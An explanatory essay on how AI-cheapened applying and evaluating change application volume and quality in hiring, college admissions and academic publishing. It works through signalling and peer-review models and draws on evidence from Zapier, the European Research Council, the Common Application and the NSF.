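# How cheap AI evaluation changes the behaviour of those being evaluated

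## What applying and judging cost, and what those costs do

Employers, universities and journals choose among people who have chosen to apply. An applicant, whether a job seeker, a student or an author, decides whether to submit, how often, and with what material. A human or AI evaluator then judges what arrives. People apply where they think it will be worthwhile, and evaluators design their procedures for the submissions they expect, so each side's behaviour depends on the other's. Artificial intelligence has made applying much less work and is now making judging less work too, so both sides are adjusting at the same time.

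In 2025 Zapier, a company whose software connects other programs, advertised a software engineering job and received several thousand applications in 48 hours. It promises every candidate an answer within seven days. St.Dic (2025), Zapier's head of talent, writes in *Applying to Zapier?* that the initial interviews alone would have taken recruiters hundreds of hours, and that up to 30% of applications were fraudulent. The company responded with an AI screener (an AI system that scores, ranks, interviews or filters applicants). After a recruiter first looked at their application, candidates could take a 15 to 20 minute call with an AI interviewer. A recruiter then reviewed the transcript and decided who advanced.

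Zapier's pilot included about 250 AI interviews. *AI recruiter screens* (St.Dic and Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports that Zapier screened five times as many candidates per job as before, and that probable frauds overwhelmingly avoided completing the interview. Zapier later made the AI interview, now 25 minutes long, part of the application. About 6% of candidates opted out, according to Greenhouse's *How Zapier pioneered the conversational application and saved hundreds of recruiter hours*. Greenhouse sells hiring software and has bought the firm that makes the AI interviewer, so these results come from companies with a stake in the product. Neither source describes a comparison group.

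An employer can also manage without AI screening. The Markup, a news organisation that covers technology, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Losowsky (2026), in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, describes reading them all himself. In less than a day he took the advert off three large job boards and relied on his own outreach, and far fewer suspect applications arrived. The job was now harder to find, so applying took more effort.

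### Three costs

AI has lowered the cost of submitting an application, making it convincing, and judging it. The first two make up the application cost, which is everything an applicant gives up to submit once, including money, effort, waiting time and forgone alternatives. The third is the evaluation cost, which the evaluator bears.

| Cost | Who pays | Hiring | University admissions | Journals |
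|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting | Applicant | Finding the advert, filling in the form | Fees, forms, entrance tests | Months of waiting, during which the paper usually cannot go elsewhere |
| Making it convincing | Applicant | Tailoring a cover letter | Writing the essays | Writing up the paper |
| Judging | Evaluator | Reading CVs, screening calls | Reading the essays | Referees' hours, mostly unpaid |

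Submitting has become easiest in hiring. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, quotes Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, on tools that cost about 20 dollars and apply automatically to every job on his platform. Once someone has bought the tool, each further application costs almost nothing. Axios (2026) points out that job boards' one-click features have a similar effect. Applying can also become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, received far more applications after it made the SAT entrance test optional. AI helps much less with submitting a journal article, where the main burden is the wait.

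Large language models made convincing material cheaper to produce. They are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so they can write and assess prose on request. Galdin and Silbert (2025) note in *Making Talk Cheap* that these models produce polished text in seconds at almost no cost. Tailoring an application to a job can be quite mechanical. Losowsky asked applicants why they wanted the job and kept getting the same four sentences, which summarised in turn one part of The Markup's "About" page, the top of the advert, another part of the "About" page, and the rest of the advert.

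The clearest figures for judging come from admissions. Fortune (2025) reported that Virginia Tech's AI model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a human reader averages two minutes per essay. At that rate, one person would need about 8,300 hours to read them all, which fits the university's estimate that the model saves at least 8,000 hours. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) says a human reviewer takes half an hour per application and an AI takes seconds. In research, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that produced an AI-written review of every paper within 24 hours, for less than a dollar each.

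Savings in hiring are harder to measure. Zapier's pilot saved recruiters 84 hours over about 250 interviews, or roughly 20 minutes per candidate. Greenhouse later estimated that the same company saved 228 hours over 273 conversations, or about 50 minutes each. By then the interviews were longer and took place at an earlier stage, but much of the difference is probably due to different assumptions about what recruiters would otherwise have done.

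### Why a cost can be useful

An application cost discourages people from applying where they expect to fail. Suppose a job is worth 5,000 dollars more to someone than their next best option, and applying takes an evening they value at 50 dollars. Applying is worthwhile if their chance of success is above 1%. Someone whose chance is exactly 1% is the marginal applicant, who just breaks even. People with a lower chance stay away, which is called self-screening. This helps the evaluator because applicants know things about themselves that an application doesn't reveal, and they use that knowledge to decide whether to apply, before the evaluator has read anything. If a tool cuts the cost of applying to 50 cents, the marginal applicant becomes someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

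Self-screening works even if the application itself reveals nothing. A cost can also carry information when it is lower for able people than for others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the conditions, using education as the example. An employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the firm. A level *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, and it changes nobody's productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some bar *y\** and 1 to everybody else. Education that falls short of the bar doesn't raise pay, and neither does any beyond it, so each worker chooses either no education or exactly *y\**.

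- The less productive choose none if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so the bar must be above 1.
- The more productive choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so the bar must be below 2.

If the bar is set at 1.5, a less productive worker who clears it keeps 0.5 after the cost of the education, and does better taking the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker keeps 1.25, and so gets the education. The next round of hiring then confirms the employer's belief about educated workers. Education here is a costly signal, an action that reveals ability because it costs more able people less. Spence counted time and psychological strain among the costs, and said the idea also applies to admissions.

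Cover letters and essays can work in the same way, and Galdin and Silbert found that on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short coding jobs, they did so until language models arrived. Spence's arithmetic suggests that a signal can survive when writing takes less effort, provided employers can raise the bar. Suppose AI cuts both groups' costs to a tenth, to *y*/10 and *y*/20. At the old bar of 1.5 everyone now signals and the employer learns nothing, but a new bar anywhere between 10 and 20 separates the groups again. Employers can't keep raising the bar for a cover letter, though, because once it fits the advert perfectly, it can't fit any better.

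AI may also close the gap between the groups. If everybody spends *y*/10, any bar high enough to deter the less productive also deters the more productive, so no bar can separate them. There is some evidence of such narrowing. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that an AI letter-writing tool improved the letters of weaker writers most. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, worry about nearly the opposite case, in which people still differ greatly in how easily they can produce a good application, but for reasons unrelated to the job. They observe that among surgeons with comparable records, skill at polishing a CV with AI need not reflect skill at surgery.

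A letter that took hours to write also showed that the applicant wanted this job in particular, the economist Judd Kessler writes in a column for Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. He adds that an hour spent having coffee with a current employee still shows this, because the applicant can't use that hour to pursue another job.

### Whom a cost keeps out

None of this makes a high application cost good in itself. In Spence's example, if half the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.25, so both groups lose. (The example leaves out whatever a firm gains from putting the right person in the right job, which is usually why it wants to tell people apart.)

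Application requirements can also deter the wrong people. Qian and Yu link these requirements to the economics of ordeals, which are burdens that improve the choice of recipients when they weigh more heavily on people the programme was not meant for. An application fee often does not improve the choice, because it deters poor students more than rich ones regardless of ability. A long form deters someone with two jobs. Missing information can also keep people from applying. A strong student whose school has never sent anyone to a selective university may not apply because she guesses that her chance is 1% when it is 30%. Spence explained in a footnote that such errors can last because an employer receives no data that could correct a mistaken belief about a group that never applies.

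AI interviews add this kind of burden, and Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates drop out when an employer requires one. *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) describes the same reluctance among people who already have jobs, a group that many employers want to attract. In a hiring experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), 4,323 people applied to four LinkedIn adverts and 1,108 completed the AI interview. Those counts alone don't show whether the people who didn't complete it were good candidates or had never been serious about applying.

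### What AI screeners do today

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review systems that extract facts from CVs and search for, filter, rank, assess and interview candidates. None of the 40 works they coded established that an AI can safely make the final hiring decision. But much of the practical power lies in the earlier stages, where software can make most of the rejections even if people make every final decision. Filters match keywords and compute scores, and Axios notes that they can keep an application from ever reaching a human. The Irish Times (2026) reports, in *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage*, that AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications.

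AI interviews have spread quickly. In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). The interviews typically take place at the screening stage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot*, 2026).

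Universities and conferences have so far tended to use AI alongside human evaluators. Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of two human essay readers with a model to keep pace with the volume of applications. A second person steps in when the human's and the model's scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. At AAAI-26, AI drafted reviews that authors and organisers could compare with the human ones.

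### How applicants can respond

Applicants can change the volume of applications they send. The quality of the pool can also change when applying becomes easier, and it may rise or fall, because the new applicants include both people who had rightly expected to fail and able people whom the effort or expense had kept out. Applicants can also change their targeting, which means shaping a submission, or choosing where to send it, to suit a particular evaluator. Losowsky's four-sentence answers were a crude example of targeting.

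Making it easier to apply and making it easier to judge applicants need not produce the same responses. Zapier's AI interview makes judging easier but applying harder, because it saves the recruiter's time and takes 25 minutes of the applicant's. Chait relies on the second effect when he argues, in Royle's article, that nobody would send out thousands of automatic applications if each one meant sitting an interview. A CV filter saves the employer's time but takes no more of the applicant's, so it doesn't give mass applicants that reason to stop. Chait also describes an "AI doom loop", in which employers turn to AI to cope with the flood of applications and the candidates they overlook apply to still more jobs. Researchers have studied the effects of easier applying in some detail. They have done far less work on whether easier judging leads to more applications, which the loop also requires,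 and Chait offers that step as an observation from his own business.

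## The decision to apply: a model of cost, accuracy and volume

Every applicant weighs the cost of applying against the chance of success, and AI can raise or lower either. Whether easier judging brings in more applications depends on how it changes the two. Economists have built models of this decision that are simple enough to work through by hand.

### An example with no limit on places

In an invented example, a foundation gives a prize worth 10 to everyone who passes its assessment. There are 100 strong candidates and 900 weak ones, and each knows which they are. The evaluator passes 90% of the strong candidates who apply and 5% of the weak ones (the false pass rate). The cost of applying varies from person to person, spread evenly between 0 and 2.

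A strong candidate can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 from applying, which is more than it costs anyone, so all 100 apply. A weak candidate can expect 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so only the quarter whose cost is below 0.5 apply, which is 225 people. About 90 strong and 11 weak candidates pass, so 89% of the winners are strong. Self-screening accounts for much of this high share, because the other 675 weak candidates never applied.

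Suppose AI now cuts everyone's cost to a tenth, and the foundation then replaces its evaluator with an AI screener, which could be better or worse than the old evaluator.

| Situation | Range of costs | False pass rate | Weak applicants | All applicants | Passes | Strong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 to 2 | 5% | 225 | 325 | 101 | 89% |
| Cheaper applying | 0 to 0.2 | 5% | 900 | 1,000 | 135 | 67% |
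| Cheaper applying, accurate AI screener | 0 to 0.2 | 1% | 450 | 550 | 95 | 95% |
| Cheaper applying, noisy AI screener | 0 to 0.2 | 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 180 | 50% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in the first and second rows. The share of weak winners rises to a third in the second only because weak applicants no longer screen themselves out.

The accurate screener rejects more of the weak candidates who apply and deters others from applying. If all 900 weak candidates still applied, 9 would pass and 91% of the winners would be strong. But half of the weak candidates no longer find it worth applying, which raises the share of strong winners to 95% and saves the foundation 450 assessments. A screener with a false pass rate of 3% would still receive all 1,000 applications, because applying costs at most 0.2 and any chance above 2% is worth that cost. When applying costs less, an evaluator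 has to be more accurate to deter weak candidates.

The number of winners in this example ranges from 95 to 180, and the foundation pays them all. Most employers and journals can't vary the number they accept so widely. A firm with one vacancy hires one person no matter how many applicants would do the job well, so each applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

### A journal with a fixed number of places

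*Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2024) models applicants competing for limited research funding. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) applies the model to journals. In this version, a research community has one elite journal and one very large journal that publishes everything else. Every author has one paper and decides whether to submit it to the elite journal first.

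The model needs a few symbols:

- *θ* is the paper's true quality, which nobody observes. Across papers it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- *X* is the author's private sense of that quality. It equals *θ* plus an error with standard deviation *σX*.
- *q* is the author's rank by that private sense, from 0 for the least confident author to 1 for the most confident.
- *Y* is the review score. It equals *θ* plus an error with standard deviation *σY*, which is the review noise.
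- *a*(*q*) is the chance that author *q*'s paper scores high enough for the journal to accept it.
- *v* is what an author gains from appearing in the elite journal, compared with appearing later in the other one.
- *c* is the application cost, including the delay in publishing elsewhere.
- *k* is the share of all the community's papers that the elite journal has room for.

Authors submit if *v* · *a*(*q*) is greater than *c*. More confident authors have better chances, so there is a marginal applicant, *q̂*, for whom *v* · *a*(*q̂*) = *c*, and only authors ranked above *q̂* submit. The journal also fills its pages, so the chances of all the authors who submit must add up to its capacity, ∫ *a*(*q*) d*q* = *k*, with the integral running from *q̂* to 1. The journal meets this condition by moving its bar, the lowest review score it accepts.

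Bergstrom and Gross illustrate the model with *k* = 0.2, meaning the journal can take one paper in five, and *v*/*c* = 5, meaning publication is worth five times what it costs to submit. The marginal applicant therefore has a 20% chance of acceptance. Only the ratio of *v* to *c* matters, so halving the cost has the same effect on submissions as doubling the reward.

### Why noisier review draws more submissions

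Suppose reviews become noisier but the same authors keep submitting. The marginal applicant needs a 20% chance of acceptance to make submitting worthwhile, so suppose the journal sets its bar to give her exactly that. Because scores now depend more on luck and less on the paper, the authors ranked above her, who have better papers, are less likely to be accepted than before. Her chance is unchanged and theirs are lower, so the journal accepts too few papers to fill its pages. To fill them it must lower the bar, which raises her chance above 20%. Authors just below her, who had stayed away, now find it worthwhile to submit.

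More accurate review, by contrast, reduces submissions. Good papers get in more reliably, which leaves less space for weaker ones, so the least confident authors don't submit.

This result depends on the fixed capacity. Adda and Ottaviani show that if the bar never moved, noise could either attract or deter the marginal applicant, because it helps someone who needs luck to clear the bar and can only hurt someone whose work already clears it. When the evaluator must give out a fixed number of prizes, more noise always means more applications.

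A lower submission cost also brings in more authors. If *c* halves, the minimum chance of acceptance that makes submitting worthwhile falls from 20% to 10%. To keep the same authors away, the journal would have to raise its bar until those who were previously just willing to submit had only a 10% chance. But that bar would also reject many papers by stronger authors and leave pages empty, so the journal raises its bar by less, and more people submit.

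Bergstrom and Gross present their results as graphs, so I solved their two conditions numerically, with *σX* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, to get the approximate figures below. The fourth column shows the share of the total value of publication that remains after subtracting everyone's submission costs. The last column compares the average quality of the published papers with what the journal would achieve if it could pick out the best fifth perfectly.

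| Review noise (*σY*) | *v*/*c* | Authors who submit | Value authors keep after costs | Quality published, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 48% | 52% | 89% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% | 45% | 76% |
| 2 | 5 | 66% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 63% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 74% | 63% | 73% |
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 55% | 48% |

Doubling the review noise from its level in the second row raises submissions from 55% to 66% of all papers, which gives reviewers a fifth more to read. Authors as a group are also worse off, because more of them bear the cost of submitting while the journal publishes the same number of papers. With *v*/*c* = 5, the worst case is a journal whose reviews are pure chance. Everyone would submit with a 20% chance of acceptance, and total submission costs would equal the whole value of being published.

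Halving the cost of submission makes reviewers much worse off, because 74% of authors now submit. Authors are better off in this case, but Bergstrom and Gross point out that they could also end up worse off, since more of them bear the cost even though it is lower for each. Readers are barely affected, because quality falls only from 76% to 73%.

A lower submission cost can improve what the journal publishes, even though it brings in more papers. With accurate review (*σY* = 0.5), halving the cost raises quality very slightly, but with poor review (*σY* = 2) it lowers quality from 56% to 48%. When reviewers are better judges than authors, the journal benefits from seeing papers whose authors had underrated them, but when authors judge better, their decision not to submit is more useful to the journal than a review. At these settings, doubling the review noise harms readers far more than halving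 the application cost does.

### A test with European research grants

Adda and Ottaviani tested the link between noise and volume at the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's largest research funder. The ERC has separate panels for different subjects. It used to set a fixed budget for each of three broad areas and divide it among that area's panels in proportion to the applications they received. In 2014, it began dividing the whole budget among all the panels in proportion to applications. Panels in history and cultural studies, where referees often disagree, now competed for money with panels in mathematics, where they mostly agree.

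The ERC doesn't release its referees' grades, so Adda and Ottaviani measured disagreement at the Research Council of Norway. They had about 40,000 grades, roughly four for each application, and used a text classifier to match every Norwegian application to an ERC panel. After the reform, a panel whose noise was one standard deviation higher relative to its competitors received about 0.4 standard deviations more applications. Funding rose by 60% for the social sciences and humanities and fell by 20% for the life sciences.

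This is evidence that people apply more where judging is less predictable, and it comes from a change that individual applicants didn't choose. It is weaker evidence of the effect's size elsewhere, because at the ERC more applications bring a panel more money, which attracts further applicants, whereas a journal with fixed space doesn't grow this way. The test also depends on Norwegian referees disagreeing about the same subjects as European ones. The study covered a change in which panels competed with each other, and no panel's referees became more or less accurate during it.

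### What changes when AI makes judging cheap

The model has no symbol for the cost of evaluation. Cheaper evaluation affects applicants only through the other quantities, and it can change several of them at once.

Faster decisions lower the application cost. A journal that used AI to answer within a day would remove most of an author's wait. More authors would then risk submitting to it, even if its decisions were only as good as before. Employers who answer quickly may see the same effect, unless the new procedure also takes more of the candidate's time, as Zapier's AI interview does.

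AI can make evaluation more or less accurate. *The Price of Submission* (2026) cites evaluations in economics and finance in which language models could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, although in economics the authors' names and affiliations affected the scores. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models reviewers who, once AI can write a plausible report, are tempted to submit one without reading the paper, leaving the journal with more reports but less information. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the first effect lowers *σY* and the second raises it.

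The table shows that speed and accuracy can have opposite effects on the number of submissions. If an AI evaluator halves both the review noise and the cost of submitting, submissions rise from 55% to 63% despite the greater accuracy. The quality of what the journal publishes also rises, from 76% to 90% of the best possible. An editor who looked only at the number of submissions might conclude that the new evaluator had failed.

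Cheap evaluation also lets an evaluator handle more applications, but it doesn't create more prizes. An employer that can interview 1,000 people instead of 50 still has one job to fill. If it invites everyone to apply because it can now interview more people, the average applicant's chance falls, and the extra applicants spend time competing for the same job.

Extra prizes, by contrast, attract more applicants. In 2009 a stimulus bill gave the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, several billion dollars more for grants. Applications for the part of this money open to new proposals rose so much that the success rate fell, according to Adda and Ottaviani.

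Some evaluators let the number of prizes grow with the number of applicants. Acceptance rates at major computer science conferences have stayed fairly stable as submissions have grown, so a larger pool means more accepted papers. Adda and Ottaviani find that noise has an even stronger effect on volume under such a rule. They also find that perfect evaluation can leave nobody applying. Suppose applicants know exactly where they rank, and 30% of those who apply must win. The bottom 70% know they will lose, so they stay away. The number of prizes then shrinks to 30% of the smaller pool, the bottom 70% of that pool drop out as well, and so on until nobody applies. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. It doesn't arise with a fixed number of prizes, because exactly as many people apply as there are prizes and all of them win.

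*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) uses a separate model and reaches a similar view of AI's effects on journals. AI may greatly increase submissions, add reviewing capacity or make reviews more accurate, and the direction of each effect on the outcome depends on conditions.

### When a heavier load makes judging worse

The model so far assumes that the number of submissions doesn't affect how well reviewers judge them, but Bergstrom and Gross argue that it probably does. Editors ask their best reviewers first. When submissions rise, editors must either ask those reviewers to do more or turn to people who know the subject less well, and either way the reviews get noisier. Noisier reviews attract more submissions, which make the reviews noisier still. Accurate reviewing can also reinforce itself, because it discourages submissions that are unlikely to be accepted,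 which leaves reviewers more time for each paper.

The model includes this loop by letting the review noise, *σY*, rise with the share of authors who submit, *L*. One calculation uses *σY* = 0.25 + √*L*. At *v*/*c* = 5 this gives a noise close to 1, so the starting point is almost the same as before. When the cost of submitting is halved, *L* rises to 74% without the loop. With the loop, the extra papers raise the noise to about 1.12, and *L* ends two or three percentage points higher.

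The loop therefore makes the increase larger in this example, but each round adds less than the one before, and the process soon settles. Submissions would keep growing until every author submitted every paper only if noise rose so steeply with load that each round added more papers than the last. Bergstrom and Gross mention this possibility in a footnote to their preprint, but they think it unlikely under reasonable settings and note that peer review has not fully unravelled so far. They told UW News, the University of Washington's news service, that peer review would not suddenly collapse, though a few more cracks might appear. They base this on judgement and experience, and don't prove that collapse is impossible. In the model of *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), growing submission pressure can make a working equilibrium disappear abruptly.

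The strength of the loop depends on how much load harms accuracy, and the best available measurements suggest a small effect. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) studied review scores from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025, as the number of papers in their data grew from 489 to 11,513. They estimated the noise in each paper's average score from how much its reviewers disagreed, and found that a doubling of submissions was associated with only about 4% more noise. If that figure applied to the example above, the rise in submissions from 55% to 74% would make reviews about 2% noisier, and the loop would hardly matter.

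But Tang and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound, because ICLR went from about three reviews per paper to about four, and averaging more scores hides some of the decline in the quality of each one. The disagreement between individual reviewers of the same paper grew by more than a third. Many journals can't add reviewers as they grow, which is the situation Bergstrom and Gross have in mind. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because reviewers can agree and be wrong. If several relied on the same language model, for instance, their scores might move closer together without becoming more accurate.

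Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, provides a more direct comparison. In 2014 it sent a sample of papers to two independent panels, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Tang and colleagues report that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received five times as many submissions, and found the same rate of disagreement. There is good evidence that noisy evaluation attracts applications, but the evidence that more applications make evaluation noisier is much weaker.

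The loop could still be stronger where people can apply many times. Bergstrom and Gross extend their model to several equally good journals, where authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. Authors with little confidence become less likely to start, because resubmitted papers increase the competition at every journal. Those who do start may submit several times, and in Bergstrom and Gross's worked example the total load on reviewers rises. Noise makes this worse, because authors learn little about their paper from an unreliable journal's rejection and so have less reason to stop.

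In the model's extreme case, authors know the quality of their papers exactly and can try as many journals as they like. Authors submit only the best papers, just enough to fill the available space, and keep trying journals until one accepts each paper. Since every submitted paper is eventually published, the only effect of review is to make rejection common enough that nobody else finds it worth submitting.

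### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that authors have a reasonable idea of how good their work is. Self-screening is worth less if they don't. Author error and review noise have the same effect on the number of submissions in Bergstrom and Gross's equations, so doubling *σX* instead of *σY* also raises the share of authors who submit from 55% to 66%. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) uses a different model, in which a conference sets a quality bar instead of filling a fixed number of places. The burden on reviewers is also much heavier in that model when authors misjudge their own papers. The paper suggests that authors could judge their work more accurately if they showed early drafts to colleagues, but expresses doubt that this would stop them from overrating it.

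Applicants in the model also know their chances. In practice, an employer can install a more accurate AI screener without outsiders noticing, and weak candidates will then keep applying. In the opening example, 450 weak candidates stay away because they know that the false pass rate has fallen to 1%. Until they learned that, the foundation would get only the direct benefit of better decisions. Some strong candidates may also stay away from an accurate AI screener because they believe it rejects people at random.

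Bergstrom and Gross treat the value of winning, *v*, as fixed and the same for everyone. They assume that the scientific community sets it and that no single journal can change it. Yet a journal that publishes weaker papers may lose prestige, which would make it less attractive and slow the rise in submissions. Tang and colleagues allow for this by making the reward for publication depend on the average quality of the venue's papers. The journal model also gives everyone the same costs, so it leaves out fees and other burdens that are harder on poorer applicants.

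Bergstrom and Gross consider their most important simplification to be treating each paper's quality as fixed. In practice, authors decide how much work to put into a paper with the evaluator in mind. Mu (2025), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, models authors of differing ability who invest in their papers before submitting them. In that setting, a more accurate evaluator might lead someone with a weak paper to improve it and still submit it. The number of submissions could then stay the same while their quality rose. An evaluator that rewards polish could also lead authors to spend their effort on polish, and *Buying the Right to Monitor* includes this kind of competition among authors.

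## How many more people apply when applying gets cheaper

American colleges that began accepting a shared application form received about 12% more applications. This is the best available estimate of how much applications increase when applying gets easier, and it dates from before language models. Much larger increases have since been reported in hiring and publishing, but without a comparison that would show how much of the rise happened because applying got easier.

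The number of applications can rise because more people apply or because the same people apply to more places. The journal model above deals mainly with the first case, but much of the evidence is about people applying to more places.

### Colleges that adopted a shared form

The Common Application began in 1975, when 15 colleges agreed to accept the same form. A student fills it in once and can send it to any member, so each application after the first takes less time. About 700 colleges had joined by 2016. Because they joined in different years, *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions* (Knight and Schiff, 2022) could compare how applications changed at colleges that had joined and at colleges that had not. Its data cover more than 1,600 four-year colleges from 1990 to 2016.

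Colleges choose when to join, and those that join may already be growing more popular, so Knight and Schiff made a second comparison using only colleges that joined at some point. For example, they compared colleges that joined in 2000 with colleges that joined from 2003 to 2005, using data from 1995 to 2002. Applications to the two groups had followed similar trends before the first group joined.

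| Outcome after joining | Compared with all other colleges | Compared with colleges that joined 3 to 5 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | +12% | +11% |
| Students admitted | +11% | +8% |
| Yield (share of admitted students who enrol) | −9% | −7% |
| Acceptance rate | No clear change | −3% |
| Share of students from other states | +1.4 points | +0.6 points |
| Non-white share of the entering class | +0.8 points | +1.9 points |
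| Share of undergraduates with Pell Grants, which go to low-income students | −2.4 points | −1.0 point |

Applications rose by about 10% in the year a college joined, and in the first comparison the gain reached roughly 23% after eight years. Some of this growth probably came from the network's size. The gain was 8.5% for a college that joined when there were about 100 members and over 16% for one that joined when there were 700.

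Knight and Schiff also checked whether colleges had made other changes at the same time. Application fees did not fall, and may have risen by a dollar or two, so the saving was in students' time. The number of faculty with PhDs didn't change. But they had no data on recruitment, and if a college joined as part of a wider marketing campaign, some of its gain would have come from the campaign.

The 12% is also the gain for one college, not the growth in total applications. A student who applies to a member instead of a non-member adds to the member's count without sending any more applications, and such switching would make the shared form's effect look larger than it is. An earlier study of public colleges from 1975 to 2005, by Liu, Ehrenberg and Mrdjenovic, found a smaller gain of 6% and a 3% fall in yield. Knight and Schiff think their larger figures may reflect changes in the platform since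 then.

### Why more applications can leave students worse off

Knight and Schiff explain the fall in yield with a model of a student who is deciding whether to apply to a second college. Each college admits a share *Q* of its applicants. With probability *Q*² both admit her, and she can choose between them after seeing their scholarship offers. With probability *Q*(1 − *Q*) only her second choice admits her, and she is glad to have it. She applies to both if

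*Q*² · (*C*₁₂ − *C*₁) + *Q*(1 − *Q*) · *C*₂ ≥ *f*

Here *C*₁ is the value of an offer from her first choice alone, *C*₂ the value of an offer from her second choice alone, *C*₁₂ the value of having both, and *f* the cost of the second application. In an invented example, *C*₁ is 10, *C*₂ is 8, *C*₁₂ is 11, and each college admits half its applicants. The second application is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 2.25, so she will send it if a shared form cuts its cost from 3 to 1.

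Other students do the same, and the colleges have no more places than before. Each college admits a smaller share of its applicants but makes more offers, because more of those it admits now go elsewhere. In the simplest version of the model, every student ends up worse off, because the first application costs as much as before but is less likely to succeed, and the second is worth no more than it costs. Knight and Schiff note that this leaves out some possible benefits, such as more people going to college at all. Students with high test scores gain in a version where colleges can recognise and admit them.

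The shared form also appears to have helped richer students more. It saved time but left the fees in place, so it did little for students who couldn't afford more fees. That would explain why the share of students with Pell Grants fell, although the grant figures cover all undergraduates and so change slowly when the entering class changes. Test scores rose somewhat among the strongest students, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much of this was due to joining.

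Even small costs seem to discourage applications. Knight and Schiff cite work by Pallais on the ACT, a college entrance test, which let students send a few score reports for free and charged 6 dollars for each additional one. When the ACT increased the number of free reports, students sent many more of them. Knight and Schiff also cite a study by Smith, Hurwitz and Howell, which found that fees and essay requirements reduce applications.

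Changing the reward can have a much larger effect than making it easier to apply. Research for Action (2026) describes a university that wrote to students, encouraging them to apply and promising four years without tuition or fees if they were admitted. The share who applied rose from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled rose from 12% to 27%. Applying took no less work, but students now knew what they would get if they were admitted.

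### The latest Common Application totals

The Common Application handled 10,786,782 first-year applications in the 2025–26 season, 6% more than the year before, according to Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*. The number of applicants rose by only 2%, to 1,527,328. Applicants sent an average of 7.06 applications each, up from 6.79.

Since 2016–17, total applications have grown by 154%, the number of applicants by 70% and applications per applicant by 49%. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up to the total, a little over half of the growth came from additional applicants and the rest from applicants applying to more colleges each.

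Both parts of the increase have causes other than AI. The number of member colleges rose from 701 to 1,146, so many of the additional applicants would previously have applied through another system. Each student can also send the same form to more colleges. Applications per member college rose by about 55% over the nine years, far less than the 154% rise in total applications, and by under 2% in the latest year. The 55% is itself hard to interpret, because the number of public members tripled and public universities tend to be larger.

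Hughes and colleagues also note that applications began to rise more sharply after 2019–20, when many colleges stopped requiring test scores. That was well before language models came into common use. More recently, colleges competing for students have simplified admissions, as Marcus (2026) describes in *As courting students gets tougher, colleges vie to make the admissions process*.

Growth has been uneven. The College Investor reports that 41.3% of member colleges received fewer applications in 2025–26 than the year before. Students who apply to more colleges don't necessarily increase applications at every college, and a college that has lost its appeal may get fewer however easy it is to apply.

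International applications show that factors other than the ease of applying can strongly affect how many people apply. Palmer (2026) reports in *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?* that international applicants were up 9% on a year earlier by 1 November 2026, after a fall of about the same size the year before. The number of domestic applicants barely changed, from 908,867 to 913,107. The form was just as easy to use in the year when international numbers fell, and Palmer links the fall and the recovery to the government's crackdown on student visas and the political outlook.

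### Grant proposals without deadlines

Making it more convenient to apply can also reduce applications. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used to accept proposals for four of its earth science programmes twice a year. In *Removal of deadlines for program solicitations within the Surface Earth Processes Section*, the NSF announced that researchers could submit at any time from 16 April 2015. The programmes had received 804 proposals in 2014. In the 11 months from April 2015 they received 327, according to a news report quoted in *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016).

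That is a fall of 59%, or about 56% after adjusting for the missing month. The first year may exaggerate the effect, since the last deadlines were in January 2015 and some researchers would have hurried to meet them. But the fall lasted, and proposals to other programmes fell too. Fox, Chandler and colleagues reviewed the NSF's internal analyses in *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (2022) and found falls of 35% to 63%. The smallest was in a scheme that went from 31 proposals to 20, so it could easily be chance. The largest was in hydrology, from about 240 proposals a year to fewer than 90.

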